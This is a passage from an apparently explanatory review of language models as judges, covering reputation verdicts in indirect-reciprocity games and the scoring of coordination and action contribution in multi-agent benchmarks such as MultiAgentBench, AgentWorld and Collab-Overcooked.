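If *r* starts at exactly 100%, it stays there. But if a few mistakes bring it down to 98%, it falls to 96%, then 92%, 86% and 76%, and eventually settles at 50%. At that point everyone has a good reputation half the time, including people who never help. Refusing to help doesn't hurt their reputation, so their strategy spreads.

*Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) describes a known trade-off in the theory, in which norms that use more context can judge refusals better but may be more vulnerable to noise and errors. So we can't say whether Llama 3.3 70B is a better judge of cooperation than Claude 3.5 Haiku without knowing who will see the verdicts, because a different audience would change the joint outcome even though the models' labels would stay the same.

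### A small error in the common case

GPT-4o's norm gave a low level of cooperation under public reputations, even though its answers about bad recipients were fairly close to Simple Standing, which does well there. Pires and colleagues attribute this to its answers about good recipients, because it approved of donors who refused to help them about 20% of the time.

This error matters because it comes up so often. When a population is cooperating, nearly every recipient has a good reputation, so a free-rider who refuses to help is nearly always refusing a good person. Solving the equations for a population of discriminators shows that a person who never helps would have a good reputation about 22% of the time under GPT-4o's norm, compared with 3% under Simple Standing. The discriminators would help that person each of those times and get nothing back.

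Other pairs of models support this explanation. Phi-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged donors to bad recipients similarly, but Phi-4 approved of only 3% of refusals to good recipients, while Gemini 2.0 Flash approved of 25%. Pires and colleagues found a large gap in cooperation between the two norms. Averaging the judges' accuracy over the four kinds of case would miss most of the damage to cooperation, because the cases are equally common in the prompts but not in the population.

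### Names and topics

The models' verdicts also varied with people's first names, which have nothing to do with helping or reputation. Each of the sixteen names in the prompts suggests a gender and one of four regions of the world, and the prompts include no other information about who the people are. Averaged over all the models, changing the suggested gender or region shifted the share of good labels by up to almost 10%. The models were more likely to approve when a woman refused a man than when a man refused a woman. Differences between regions were larger when the donor's and recipient's names suggested different regions.

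The topic mattered more. Models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient when the prompt described a specific need and spelled out the cost and benefit (the recipient needs money to eat, say) than when it only mentioned helping in general. Most people would also think it worse to refuse a hungry person than to refuse an unspecified favour, so some of this difference is reasonable, and much easier to defend than a verdict that changes with the name.

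Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Small gave consistent verdicts across names, phrasings and topics. Grok 2 and Llama 3.3 70B were among the least consistent. This is a particular problem for Llama 3.3 70B, because its norm works only if observers agree. Observers who described the same event to the model in their own words might get different verdicts, which would make reputations less public even if everyone used the same model.

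### Whether anyone would adopt the verdicts

The cooperation index is calculated rather than measured in a real group. The calculation assumes that everyone consults the same language model about every donor and fully accepts its verdict. Pires and colleagues say that whether people would do this still has to be tested. There is evidence that language models can influence people's opinions, but much less about whether people follow their advice on who deserves help. The supplement to the published version also covers populations that a model influences only partly.

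*Picking strategies in games of cooperation* points out that standard models of indirect reciprocity assume everyone uses the same norm, even though experiments show that people's norms vary. Observers would disagree more often if a population had several norms, which makes the pessimistic results for private reputations more relevant.

Full adoption is more plausible for AI agents, because whoever runs a platform could make its agents use a single judge's verdicts. *Talk Judge Cooperate Gossip Driven Indirect Reciprocity in Self Interested LLM Agents* (2026) argues that such agents need indirect reciprocity in large decentralised systems, where they can't count on meeting the same partner again. But language-model agents might not stick to three fixed strategies or copy whoever earns the most, so the index may not apply to them.

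The calculation is still useful for comparing norms because it applies the same assumptions to all of them. The finding that public and private reputations favour different norms has a clear mechanism behind it, so I put much more weight on it than on the exact value of any index.

### Telling the judge to promote cooperation

If a judge's default norm is a poor one, the obvious fix is to tell it what the verdicts are for. Pires and colleagues tested four extra instructions, one at a time:

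- Universalisation: consider what would happen to cooperation if everyone formed opinions by the same reasoning.
- Empathising: consider what you would have done in the donor's place.
- Signalling: consider whether your opinion clearly rewards cooperation and discourages its absence.
- Motivation: consider that your opinion can affect whether others help in future, and that the goal is to maximise cooperation.

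The supplement to the preprint gives results for four models. The table shows how often each approved of refusing a bad recipient.

| Model | No instruction | Universalisation | Empathising | Signalling | Motivation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70% | 43% | 68% | 30% | 44% |
| Phi-4 | 53% | 47% | 84% | 37% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21% | 15% | 14% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

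The effects of empathising and universalisation depended heavily on the model. When asked to imagine being the donor, Phi-4 became much more forgiving of refusals, while Llama 3.1 8B became harsher towards donors who had helped. Llama's approval of helping a good recipient fell from 85% to 42%. Under universalisation its approval fell to 2%, so it called almost everyone bad whatever they did, which would make reputations useless in a population that adopted its judgments.

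Signalling and motivation had more consistent effects. Signalling made every model less likely to approve of refusals. Motivation moved all four models towards Image Score, slightly for Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 7B and a good deal for the other two. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, became less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient and more likely to approve of helping one (87%, up from 62%).

A judge told to maximise cooperation praises each act of cooperation and condemns each refusal, as Image Score does. Under public reputations, Image Score has an index of only 0.51, well below Simple Standing and Stern-Judging, because it punishes people who refuse to cooperate with free-riders. The instruction makes sense under private reputations, where Image Score is the only one of the four norms that sustains much cooperation.

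The motivation instruction could backfire with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Under the model's default norm and public reputations, the equations give discriminators slightly higher payoffs than people who help everyone when nearly everyone discriminates. With the instruction, people who help everyone get slightly higher payoffs, so they would tend to replace the discriminators and leave the population open to free-riders. The differences are only about 1% of the payoffs, but selection acts on them repeatedly.

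Llama 3.1 8B starts near Shunning, which has the lowest index of the four norms, so a move towards Image Score could be an improvement even under public reputations. The same instruction can therefore help or hurt depending on the model's default norm as well as on how reputations spread.

### Newer judges and larger groups

No one seems to have directly repeated the study with newer models. In the closest work, *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on groups of three. Each player can pay into a common pot, which is multiplied by some factor and then split equally among all three. A player who withholds money to punish one bad member therefore also hurts the other member.

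Wei and colleagues first worked out which norms keep cooperation stable in such groups. Under all 128 of the most robust norms, a member contributes if both of the others are good and withholds if exactly one of them is bad. This strictness stops free-riders before they can spread.

They then asked the two models to approve or disapprove of a player's action in each situation, 50 times per situation. They called the actions X and Y so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" wouldn't give the answer away. Kwon and colleagues scrambled the payoffs for a similar reason. When given only the basic facts of the game, both models made judgments close to those of Image Score, approving of contributions and disapproving of withholding in almost every situation.

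A second prompt told the models that the goal was a norm that sustains cooperation and resists free-riding, and that defection can be acceptable in some situations. Unlike the motivation instruction, this made both models more likely to approve of withholding, especially when both of the other players had bad reputations. The wording may explain the difference, because the motivation instruction asked for maximum cooperation and didn't mention free-riders. But the models and the game were different too, and the second prompt partly suggested the result by saying that defection can be acceptable.

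Even then, the models only occasionally approved when a good player withheld because of a single bad member, the case that matters most for stability. Wei and colleagues conclude that current models are "overly forgiving" as judges of reputation. That is a fair description of the verdicts, but the test is demanding. A third prompt summarised the norms that work best in two-player games, and those norms don't settle how to treat a group with one good and one bad member. To get that case right, a model would have had to work out a result that Wei and colleagues found by searching through thousands of possible norms.

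## Rating the communication and planning of language-model teams

Unlike a judge of reputation, who labels a single act, a judge of a team has to turn a long record of messages and plans into one number, usually without a formula for the right answer. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) scored the same teams on both coordination and task performance, which provides a rare chance to compare such ratings with results.

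They tested five models in six environments. In four, the agents share the goal of proposing a research idea, building a structure in the video game Minecraft, diagnosing a slow database or writing software. In the other two, buyers bargain with sellers over a product, and villagers try to find the werewolves hidden among them in the party game Werewolf.

### The coordination score

The coordination score is the average of two ratings from 1 to 5, one for communication and one for planning. Zhu and colleagues multiply it by 20, so a 3 becomes 60.

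To rate communication, the judge reads the task, a profile of each agent, the agents' relationships, their messages and the results of their work. The criteria in the prompt are whether the messages were clear, fitted the profiles and relationships, led to good decisions and moved the task forward. If the agents exchanged no messages, the communication score is 0. To rate planning, the judge reads the profiles and the plans from every round. The criteria are whether the team assigned tasks clearly, defined roles, divided the work sensibly and made progress as a result.

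The judge sees how the task went, and both prompts include questions about progress, so a good result could raise the coordination score even without better teamwork. This should bring the coordination and task scores closer together, which makes a mismatch between them more informative.

### The milestone score

Zhu and colleagues also measure progress through milestones. A language model follows the run, records each milestone the team reaches and names the agents who contributed. If agent *j* contributed to *n<sub>j</sub>* of *M* milestones, its score is *n<sub>j</sub>*/*M*, and the team's score is the average over its *N* agents:

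team milestone score = (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n<sub>N</sub>*) / (*N* × *M*)

This score mixes the team's progress with how widely the credit is spread. If five agents reach all four of their milestones and the model credits two agents for each, the team scores 8/20, or 40%, even though it completed everything.

The prompt for research tasks also tells the model to name only the top two or three contributors, so even a perfect team of seven can score at most 3/7, or about 43%, while a perfect team of three can score 100%. Zhu and colleagues found that the milestone score fell as they added agents to research teams, and they attribute this to more complex collaboration. The cap on contributors could explain at least part of the fall.

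### The task score

The task score rates the team's final result, and its source differs between environments:

- **Minecraft:** a program counts the share of blocks with the correct type, position and orientation.
- **Database:** each case has one true cause out of five possible causes. The team names two, and a program checks whether the true one is among them.
- **Werewolf:** the score averages the villagers' completion of daily objectives, such as voting out a werewolf, with the share of full games they win.
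- **Coding:** Zhu and colleagues list this with the rule-based scores, but their appendix describes a five-point rubric that covers documentation and innovation as well as whether the code runs.
- **Research:** a language model rates the idea for innovation, safety and feasibility.
- **Bargaining:** a language model rates the agents' strategies, their progress towards a deal and how constructively they interacted.

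Only Minecraft, the database task and Werewolf clearly have a task score that doesn't rely on opinion. Coding is a doubtful case, because a program can check whether code runs, but innovation would be hard to score automatically.

### Comparing coordination with results

Each cell below gives the task score, then the coordination score. The bottom row gives Spearman's rank correlation between the two scores across the five models, which, like Kendall's tau, is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Zhu and colleagues do not report these correlations, which are calculated here from the published averages.

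| Model | Minecraft | Database | Werewolf | Coding | Research | Bargaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.1 / 54.4 | 34.0 / 40.0 | 12.6 / 60.0 | 59.9 / 67.2 | 80.9 / 52.4 | 72.8 / 73.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.2 / 75.0 | 53.0 / 37.7 | 19.8 / 60.6 | 62.1 / 67.2 | 80.8 / 49.5 | 72.1 / 71.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.2 / 69.0 | 28.5 / 40.0 | 36.3 / 76.3 | 56.6 / 74.4 | 80.0 / 72.0 | 73.2 / 69.6 |
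| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.1 / 63.6 | 45.0 / 60.9 | 15.7 / 75.9 | 55.5 / 76.2 | 70.2 / 55.9 | 71.7 / 72.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.6 / 61.5 | 45.0 / 43.2 | 14.1 / 60.1 | 65.1 / 66.3 | 84.1 / 52.0 | 74.5 / 74.2 |
| Rank correlation (n = 5) | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.9 | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0.3 |

Without ties, the formula is

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. In Minecraft, the squared differences add up to 30, so the correlation is 1 − 180/120 = −0.5.

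Five models are too few for a precise estimate. If the rankings were random, each environment would have a 1 in 60 chance of showing a perfect match or perfect reversal, so the chance of seeing at least one in six environments would be nearly 10%. Bugs in the benchmark's software may also have affected the scores. MASEval, a later evaluation toolkit, uses a copy of the benchmark with bugs fixed, but its developers say they haven't yet validated the copy's results against the original.

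Still, the table gives little reason to trust the coordination score as a proxy for task performance. Averaged over the six environments, GPT-3.5 Turbo has the highest coordination score (67.4) but the lowest task score (43.9). GPT-4o-mini has the highest task score (52.7) and the second-lowest coordination score (59.6).

In the caption to their results, Zhu and colleagues call the coordination score a good indicator of the task score because the same model leads on both in three environments. Their table shows this in only two environments, bargaining and Werewolf. If the five models were ranked at random, the same model would lead on both scores in two or more environments about a third of the time. Zhu and colleagues are more cautious in the main text, where they conclude that a model's underlying ability matters most.

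### Where the scores part and where they agree

The clearest mismatch is in Minecraft. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score of the five models, 75.0, but placed almost no blocks correctly. Zhu and colleagues traced this to its game commands. Fewer than half of them could run, compared with about 80% for the other Llama models and nearly all for the GPT models. The agents could discuss and divide the work but not carry it out. Without this model, the rank correlation rises from −0.5 to 0, so the negative correlation depends on one unusual failure, but the other four models show no positive relationship either.

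On the database task, Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest coordination score and the highest accuracy. This task is a weaker test, though, because even an excellent judge of coordination can't predict much when teams perform close to chance. A team that named two of the five causes at random would be right 40% of the time, and two of the models did worse than that.

In coding, the two models with the highest coordination scores, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, had the two lowest task scores. The ranking of all five models by coordination score was the exact reverse of their ranking by task score, but this partly reflects tiny differences, since the other three models' coordination scores were within a point of one another.

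The judge's scores track performance best in Werewolf, where Zhu and colleagues identify the judge as GPT-4o. Its coordination scores rank the models in the same order as the share of full games their villagers won: 35% for Llama 3.3 70B, 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 3% for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini, and 1% for Llama 3.1 8B. The scores track completion of the daily objectives less closely, with a rank correlation of 0.4.

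One possible reason is that villagers can hardly win without sharing information. The Seer, for example, secretly learns one player's identity each night, which helps the village only if the others learn it too. In one game the villagers lost, the Seer identified a werewolf on the first night but told nobody, and the Witch, who can save a victim, let the Seer die. In a game that Llama 3.3 70B's villagers won, the Seer announced the results of two nights' checks, gained the other players' trust and later led a successful vote against a werewolf. This explanation also fits Overcooked, where useful hand-offs tracked reward more closely in the kitchen that required them.

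Alternatively, the judge may have rated the villagers according to which side was winning. It could have inferred this from the game logs, which show who died and who was voting correctly. Zhu and colleagues didn't hide the results from the judge, so their data can't separate the two explanations.

The ratings were also coarse. Three models averaged between 60.0 and 60.6 on the 100-point scale, almost exactly 3 out of 5, so the judge probably gave most of their games a 3. It scored Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo within half a point of each other, even though one won almost four times as often as the other.

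Some evidence suggests that the scores move together when the model stays the same. When Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini on ten Minecraft tasks, both scores rose as the limit on rounds increased from one to seven. Extra rounds give a team more time to talk and to build, so the result doesn't show that better coordination caused better buildings.

### When one judge produces both scores

In research and bargaining, language models produce both the task score and the coordination score. If the two scores come from the same model or similar ones, the same bias can affect both. For example, if the judge overrates confident, polished prose, teams that write this way will get higher ratings for both their messages and their final proposal. The scores will then correlate even if coordination has no effect on the result, so a positive correlation would be weak evidence of outcome validity.

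The problem is worse in bargaining because the two rubrics overlap. The task rubric rewards constructive interaction and responsiveness to the other side, which a judge would probably also count as good communication. The scores could agree simply because they partly measure the same thing.

Neither environment shows a strong positive correlation across models, so a shared bias evidently didn't produce one. In bargaining, the five models' task scores are all within three points of one another on the 100-point scale, so there is little variation to predict.

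The problem does affect other comparisons in *MultiAgentBench*, where language models rated both task performance and coordination. Zhu and colleagues tried four ways of organising research teams, and a tree-shaped hierarchy scored lowest on both. They also compared four planning methods, and group discussion came last on every measure. Because language models gave both sets of scores, the agreement between them is only limited support for the coordination score.

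Using a different judge for each score would help. *Right Answers, Wrong States* (2026) studied teams whose members hold different information. In that study, GPT-4o, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B-A22B each judged the same seven set-ups on healthcare tasks and ranked them identically. This is reassuring because Han and Kim found that the choice of judge can change a ranking. But three judges can agree because they share a bias, so a program that measures the result is still a better check.

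### People's ratings of the same games

Zhu and colleagues compared their judge's ratings with human ratings only in Werewolf. Six annotators familiar with language-processing research rated communication and planning in 60 tasks, with two annotators per task. They received the same inputs and instructions as the judge. The table gives the average communication ratings.

| Model | People | Judge |
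| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.94 | 3.89 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.75 | 4.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.61 | 3.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.19 | 3.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.62 | 3.00 |

Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the judge's ratings are similar to people's. They report that the largest gap between the two in communication scores is 0.38, but the gap for GPT-4o-mini is 0.61. People rated GPT-4o-mini's communication a full point higher than Llama 3.1 8B's, while the judge gave both exactly 3.00.

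This check measured agreement between the judge and human raters, and averages by model can hide disagreements about individual games. It also covered the one environment where the judge's ratings tracked results well, so it doesn't explain the mismatches in Minecraft and coding. Human raters might have admired Llama 3.1 70B's plans as the judge did.

### Why talk may not predict results

Research on human teams suggests that the relationship between communication and performance varies. Marlow, Lacerenza and colleagues (2018), in *Does team communication represent a one-size-fits-all approach?*, pooled the results of many earlier studies and found that the quality of communication was more strongly related to performance than its frequency. Information elaboration had the strongest relationship with performance. One of the studies measured it by asking whether members contributed a lot of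 information during the task.

Communication was also more closely related to performance in teams whose members knew one another and in teams that met face to face. Marlow and colleagues had predicted this, partly because people in a room can see from a nod whether someone has understood. They also note earlier work on expert teams that perform well with little overt communication. *MultiAgentBench* would give a team that exchanged no messages a communication score of zero, however well it performed.

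Language-model agents aren't people, so these findings can only suggest explanations. The agents exchange text and often begin as strangers, which resembles the conditions where the relationship is weaker in human teams. The judge's rubric also rewards things with no obvious connection to results. An agent may score well on communication for staying faithful to its assigned profile, without telling its teammates anything they need to know.

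Agents can also agree at length without acting. In one Minecraft run, two agents repeatedly told each other to go to the same chest. One of them then exchanged almost identical offers of help with a third agent for several rounds, after which no agent sent another message. Zhu and colleagues present this as bad communication. A careful judge should detect the repetition, but one that checks for politeness and willingness to help would find many examples of both.

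Coordination may also be too varied for one number. *CoCoBench* (2026) scores four abilities separately: dividing tasks, doing steps in the right order, avoiding conflicts over shared resources and handing things over. Across 897 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model, the four scores were largely distinct and could differ from final task success. A team excellent at three of these abilities may still fail because of the fourth, and a single average would not show why. This problem adds to the objection in *AgentWorld* that holistic ratings are subjective, and it matters more when a rating is used to redesign a team, as in the Mimosa system.

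### Narrower labels for simulated teams

One alternative is to ask the judge to classify behaviour instead of rating its quality. Vijjini, Mysore and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks*, using two schemes from research on human groups. GPT-4.1 played the team members, and GPT-5-chat was the judge.

The first scheme, which the social psychologist Robert Bales published in 1950, has twelve categories of utterance, such as "gives information", "agrees" and "shows tension". The judge assigned one category to each turn. The second, by Meier and colleagues, has nine dimensions of collaboration, including information pooling, task division and reaching consensus. The judge read each conversation in segments of five to ten turns and listed every dimension it found in each segment. A conversation's score on a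 dimension is the percentage of segments that contain it, so it measures how often a behaviour appears, not how well the team did it.

Two of the study's authors checked 50 utterances and 50 segments. They saw each label the judge had chosen and decided whether it was correct.

| Scheme | Labels marked correct | Agreement between the two people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bales | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| Meier | 100% | 100% |

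If each person accepted 84.1% of the labels, they would agree about 73% of the time by chance (0.841² + 0.159² ≈ 0.73). The observed agreement was 72.7%, so kappa is close to zero. Its exact value depends on how often each person accepted a label, but they seem to have agreed little about which labels were wrong. The 84.1% is therefore a rough estimate of the judge's accuracy.

Seeing the judge's answer may also have made people more inclined to accept it. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) used a stricter check: two people each labelled 20 teamwork messages without seeing the judges' labels. They chose the judges' label for 33 of the 40 messages, with a kappa of 0.81. Agreement was lowest for sharing and seeking information, at 4 out of 7. In that benchmark, the label can determine how a scripted teammate responds, so a small labelling error can change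 the measured outcome. In two of the seven disagreements, the judges' label made the teammate give way, and the model under test then passed.

Vijjini and colleagues' check also couldn't measure how often the judge missed a behaviour. They acknowledge this for the Meier dimensions, where many labels can apply to a segment. A judge that listed only the most obvious dimensions could score 100% and still overlook most of the collaboration.

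### Team size, composition and goal

The simulated teams had three, five, seven or nine members, with either similar or diverse expertise. Their goals were to generate ideas, choose between options, negotiate or carry out a plan. Vijjini and colleagues ran every combination in three simulation frameworks: Sotopia, TinyTroupe and "Scripted", in which a single process generates the whole conversation. They counted an effect as significant only if its p-value was at most 0.0005, a strict threshold that allows for the many comparisons.

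The effect of team size depended on the framework. In Scripted, consensus-building rose steadily with team size. In Sotopia, the measures went up and down, and in TinyTroupe, consensus-building varied strongly with no stable trend. Real groups often find it harder to agree as they grow, so the Scripted result may reflect how one model writes a group scene. A judge that rewarded consensus would rate these larger teams higher even if their decisions were no better.

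Team composition had no significant effect on the collaboration measures. Goal type had the clearest effects. Teams carrying out a plan showed more time management and technical coordination, while teams making decisions showed more task division.

Disagreement and tension were rare in all three frameworks, and a negotiation goal did not increase them much. If nearly every team sounds cooperative, the tone of conversation can't do much to tell good teams from bad ones. Vijjini and colleagues didn't measure whether any team succeeded at its task, so we don't know whether the smoother conversations led to better results.

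## Tracing which actions contributed to success

Knowing that a team divided up its task is of limited use without knowing whether the division helped. A judge can get closer to answering that by going through the team's actions one at a time and deciding whether each helped a later action happen. *AgentWorld*, published in September 2026, builds a measure of collaboration from these yes-or-no decisions.

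The benchmark consists of 100 tasks written by people and 100 variants that Claude Opus 4.5 generated from them. Each task places 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game with forests, mines and monsters. They start in different places with different skills and equipment. Every agent takes one action per round, such as moving, harvesting, crafting an item, handing something over or sending a chat message. The limit is between 25 and 55 rounds, depending on the task. Agents can't see one another's observations or past actions, so they mostly have to coordinate by chat. A short program checks whether the team succeeded, usually from the final state of the game.

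In the simplest example, three agents have to make a magic staff. A lumberjack can chop trees for logs, and a woodworker can turn each log into four sticks. A wizard has a bead and can combine it with five sticks to make the staff. The program checks whether any agent has a staff when the run ends.

### Working backwards from the result

The measure is called Causal Collaboration Effectiveness, or effectiveness for short. The judge is GPT-4.1, and the procedure has four steps:

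1. The judge reads the objective and a list of every action in the run, then picks out the final actions that directly met the objective. In the example, this is the wizard crafting the staff.
2. A program shows the judge all the actions from one round, starting with the last, along with the later actions that the judge has already marked as contributing. The judge marks each action that enabled any of those.
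3. The newly marked actions join the list and the program moves back one round, until it reaches the start of the run.
4. The program divides the number of marked actions by the total:

effectiveness = contributing actions / all actions

In one run of the staff task, the agents took 27 actions and the judge marked 12 of them as contributing to success, so the effectiveness was 12/27, or 44.4%. The lumberjack handed over logs in rounds 2 and 4, and both transfers counted because they made later crafting possible. A team that fails its task has an effectiveness of zero by definition.

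The prompt tells the judge to mark an action if it is "even somewhat helpful" to a later one. Because this rule is lenient, *AgentWorld* recommends reading the result as an upper bound on the share of useful actions.

The table gives the results for the benchmark's four main models on the 100 human-written tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved | Effectiveness | Chat messages per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
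| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 0.320 | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | 0.294 | 26.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.0% | 0.206 | 44.1 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20.0% | 0.125 | 7.5 |

Models that sent more messages weren't reliably more successful. GPT-5 Mini sent by far the most messages and came third, while Gemini sent a quarter as many and came first. Effectiveness ranks the models in exactly the same order as success, but the way it treats failures weakens this as evidence that it measures something important.

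### Dividing by the success rate

Because failed runs score zero, a model's average effectiveness has to rise with its success rate. A team that solved half of its tasks without a single wasted action would score only 0.5. More generally:

average effectiveness = success rate × average effectiveness in successful runs

*AgentWorld* takes DeepSeek's 0.125 to mean that its agents wasted nearly 88% of their actions. But most of the shortfall comes from the 80% of tasks that DeepSeek failed, where every action counts as wasted, even if it was sensible.

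Dividing a model's effectiveness by its success rate removes this effect and leaves the average for successful runs. The next table shows the results for GPT-4.1 and for two other judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick, which *AgentWorld* used to check whether the choice of judge matters. These figures are calculated from the published averages and are not among the benchmark's reported results.

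| Model | GPT-4.1 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Llama 4 Maverick as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

With GPT-4.1 as the judge, DeepSeek moves from last place to second, and the order becomes Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-5 Mini. *AgentWorld* gives its own figures for successful runs by three of the models, and they are nearly the same: 0.653 for Claude, 0.609 for Gemini and 0.571 for GPT-5 Mini.

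The comparison between judges is more worrying. Before the division, all three judges rank the four models identically, which *AgentWorld* presents as a key advantage over holistic ratings. But a program determines the success rates, so they are the same for every judge, and they differ so much between models that they nearly determine the ranking on their own. A judge would have to rate DeepSeek's successful runs 1.8 times as effective as GPT-5 Mini's to rank DeepSeek higher. After the division, the judges no longer agree, with Claude Sonnet 4 putting DeepSeek last and Llama 4 Maverick putting it first.

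The new order isn't reliable either. On the 100 generated variants, the same division gives 0.69 for both Claude and GPT-5 Mini, 0.63 for DeepSeek and 0.47 for Gemini, so GPT-5 Mini moves from last place to a tie for first. The order is unreliable partly because each average covers only the tasks that the model solved. DeepSeek solved just 20 of the human-written tasks, and these were probably among the easier ones. Comparing the models on tasks that all of them solved would be fairer.

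Effectiveness may still reveal large differences. *AgentWorld* also reports results for two other models, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Gemma 4 26B A4B, though it describes Gemma's as provisional. Muse-Glimmer solved 38% of the human-written tasks, slightly more than GPT-5 Mini, but its effectiveness was only 0.128. Dividing effectiveness by success rate gives 0.34 for Muse-Glimmer and 0.32 for Gemma, about half the values for the four main models. The variants give similar figures, 0.35 and 0.28. If the same judge scored all six models, these two seem to waste far more of their actions even when they succeed, which their success rates alone wouldn't show.

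### What the human check covers

To check the judge's decisions, one person labelled 84 actions from 11 tasks as contributing or not. The person and GPT-4.1 agreed on 69 of them (82%), with a kappa of 0.64. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on 84% of 7,298 decisions, with a kappa of 0.66.

These kappas are much higher than those Han and Kim found when language models chose between two chatbot answers, which fits the idea that narrow factual questions are easier to agree on. But the check used only 84 labels, so sampling error alone means the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 73% to 89%. The remaining disagreements between judges were also evidently enough to reorder the models once success was taken out.

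The person followed the same lenient rule as the judge, so their agreement suggests that GPT-4.1 applies the rule much as a person would, but not that the marked actions affected the result. Testing that would mean going back to a point in the run, removing a marked action and letting the agents continue to see whether they still succeed. This would take many repeats because the agents' choices vary from run to run, but it is possible in principle in a simulated game.

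A mistake about one action can also lead to mistakes about earlier ones. Suppose the woodworker makes extra sticks that nobody uses, and the judge marks this as helpful. The judge will then look for earlier actions that enabled the extra sticks, and will probably mark the chopping and handing over of the extra logs too. *AgentWorld* argues that wrongly marking an action is a minor problem because it adds only one action to the count, but here it would probably add several. Similarly, if the judge misses an action that did contribute, it may also miss everything that led up to it.

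### Efficiency and collaboration

Even with a perfect judge, effectiveness would measure how little effort a team wastes, not how well its members work together. An agent that completed a task alone, with no wasted actions, would score 1. If one member of a three-agent team does all the work efficiently while the other two wander about, the team scores about 1/3. It gets the same score if all three members contribute equally and each wastes two-thirds of its actions.

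*AgentWorld* also defines the share of each agent's own actions that contributed, which can distinguish these cases. In the team with one worker, the three shares would be 100%, 0% and 0%, while in the wasteful but equal team each would be 33%. The main results include only the figure for the whole team.

Some tasks also make a perfect score nearly impossible. Every agent must act in every round, and waiting counts as an action. The wizard can't make a staff until the sticks arrive, so even a team that coordinates perfectly may lose marks while the wizard waits. How much it loses depends on the task, which is another reason not to compare averages over different tasks.

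The bigger limitation is that effectiveness is zero when a team fails, so it can't help evaluate weak teams that rarely succeed, where a judgment would be most useful. On average, Claude Haiku and GPT-5 Mini completed almost the same share of the checkpoints within their tasks, 62.7% and 62.6%. But GPT-5 Mini failed to finish its tasks more often, so more of its useful work is scored as zero. The backward search could perhaps start from the checkpoints a failed team reached, to give the team partial credit, but that would not identify the agent responsible for the failure.

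### Scoring actions without a judge

In a simpler environment, a program can do all of this tracing. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the cooking game so that two language-model agents, Alice and Bob, work in separate parts of a kitchen and can exchange items only across a counter. For example, Alice can fetch and chop ingredients, while Bob can cook them and deliver the dish. Only one agent knows the recipe. To get help, an agent has to send its partner a request that specifies the exact actions to take.

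There are 30 recipes at six levels of difficulty, and each has to be carried out in a fixed order. This let Sun and colleagues write down the correct sequences of actions for each agent by hand. A program then compares what the agent did with the correct sequence:

trajectory score = (1 + β²) × *D* / (*m* + β² × *n*)

Here *m* is the number of actions in the correct sequence, *n* is the number of actions the agent has taken, and *D* is the number of steps of the correct sequence it has completed in order. If there are several correct sequences, the program uses the one that gives the highest score. The constant β, which Sun and colleagues set to 0.95, controls how heavily the score penalises unnecessary actions. An agent that completes a correct sequence with no extra actions scores 1.

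The incremental score of a new action is the change it causes:

incremental score = trajectory score after the action − trajectory score before it

Suppose Alice's correct sequence has four steps: pick up an apple, put it on the chopping board, cut it and place it on the counter. So far Alice has done the first three, along with two unnecessary actions. With *m* = 4, *n* = 5 and *D* = 3, the trajectory score is 0.67. If Alice now places the apple on the counter, the score rises to 0.81, so that action has an incremental score of 0.14. If Alice picks up a second apple instead, *n* rises but *D* doesn't, so the score falls to 0.61 and the incremental score is −0.06.

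The program uses the same calculation to check requests. A request is correct if the requested actions would raise the partner's score, and a response is correct if the partner's actions do raise it. Most of the models with at least 14 billion parameters were better at responding to requests than at making them. A judge that based its scores mainly on how willingly the agents helped each other could easily miss this weakness in making requests.

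Sun and colleagues tested ten models, all older than today's. Each cell below gives the percentage of runs that succeeded, followed by the progress score, which is the average of the two agents' trajectory scores, expressed as a percentage.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94 / 85.9 | 68 / 76.6 | 4 / 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88 / 77.7 | 56 / 66.6 | 6 / 33.4 |
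| GPT-3.5 | 42 / 68.2 | 0 / 36.4 | 0 / 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 / 33.0 | 0 / 12.3 | 0 / 7.5 |

Unlike effectiveness, the progress score can distinguish between failing teams. At level 3, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B failed every time, but GPT-3.5's progress score was about three times as high.

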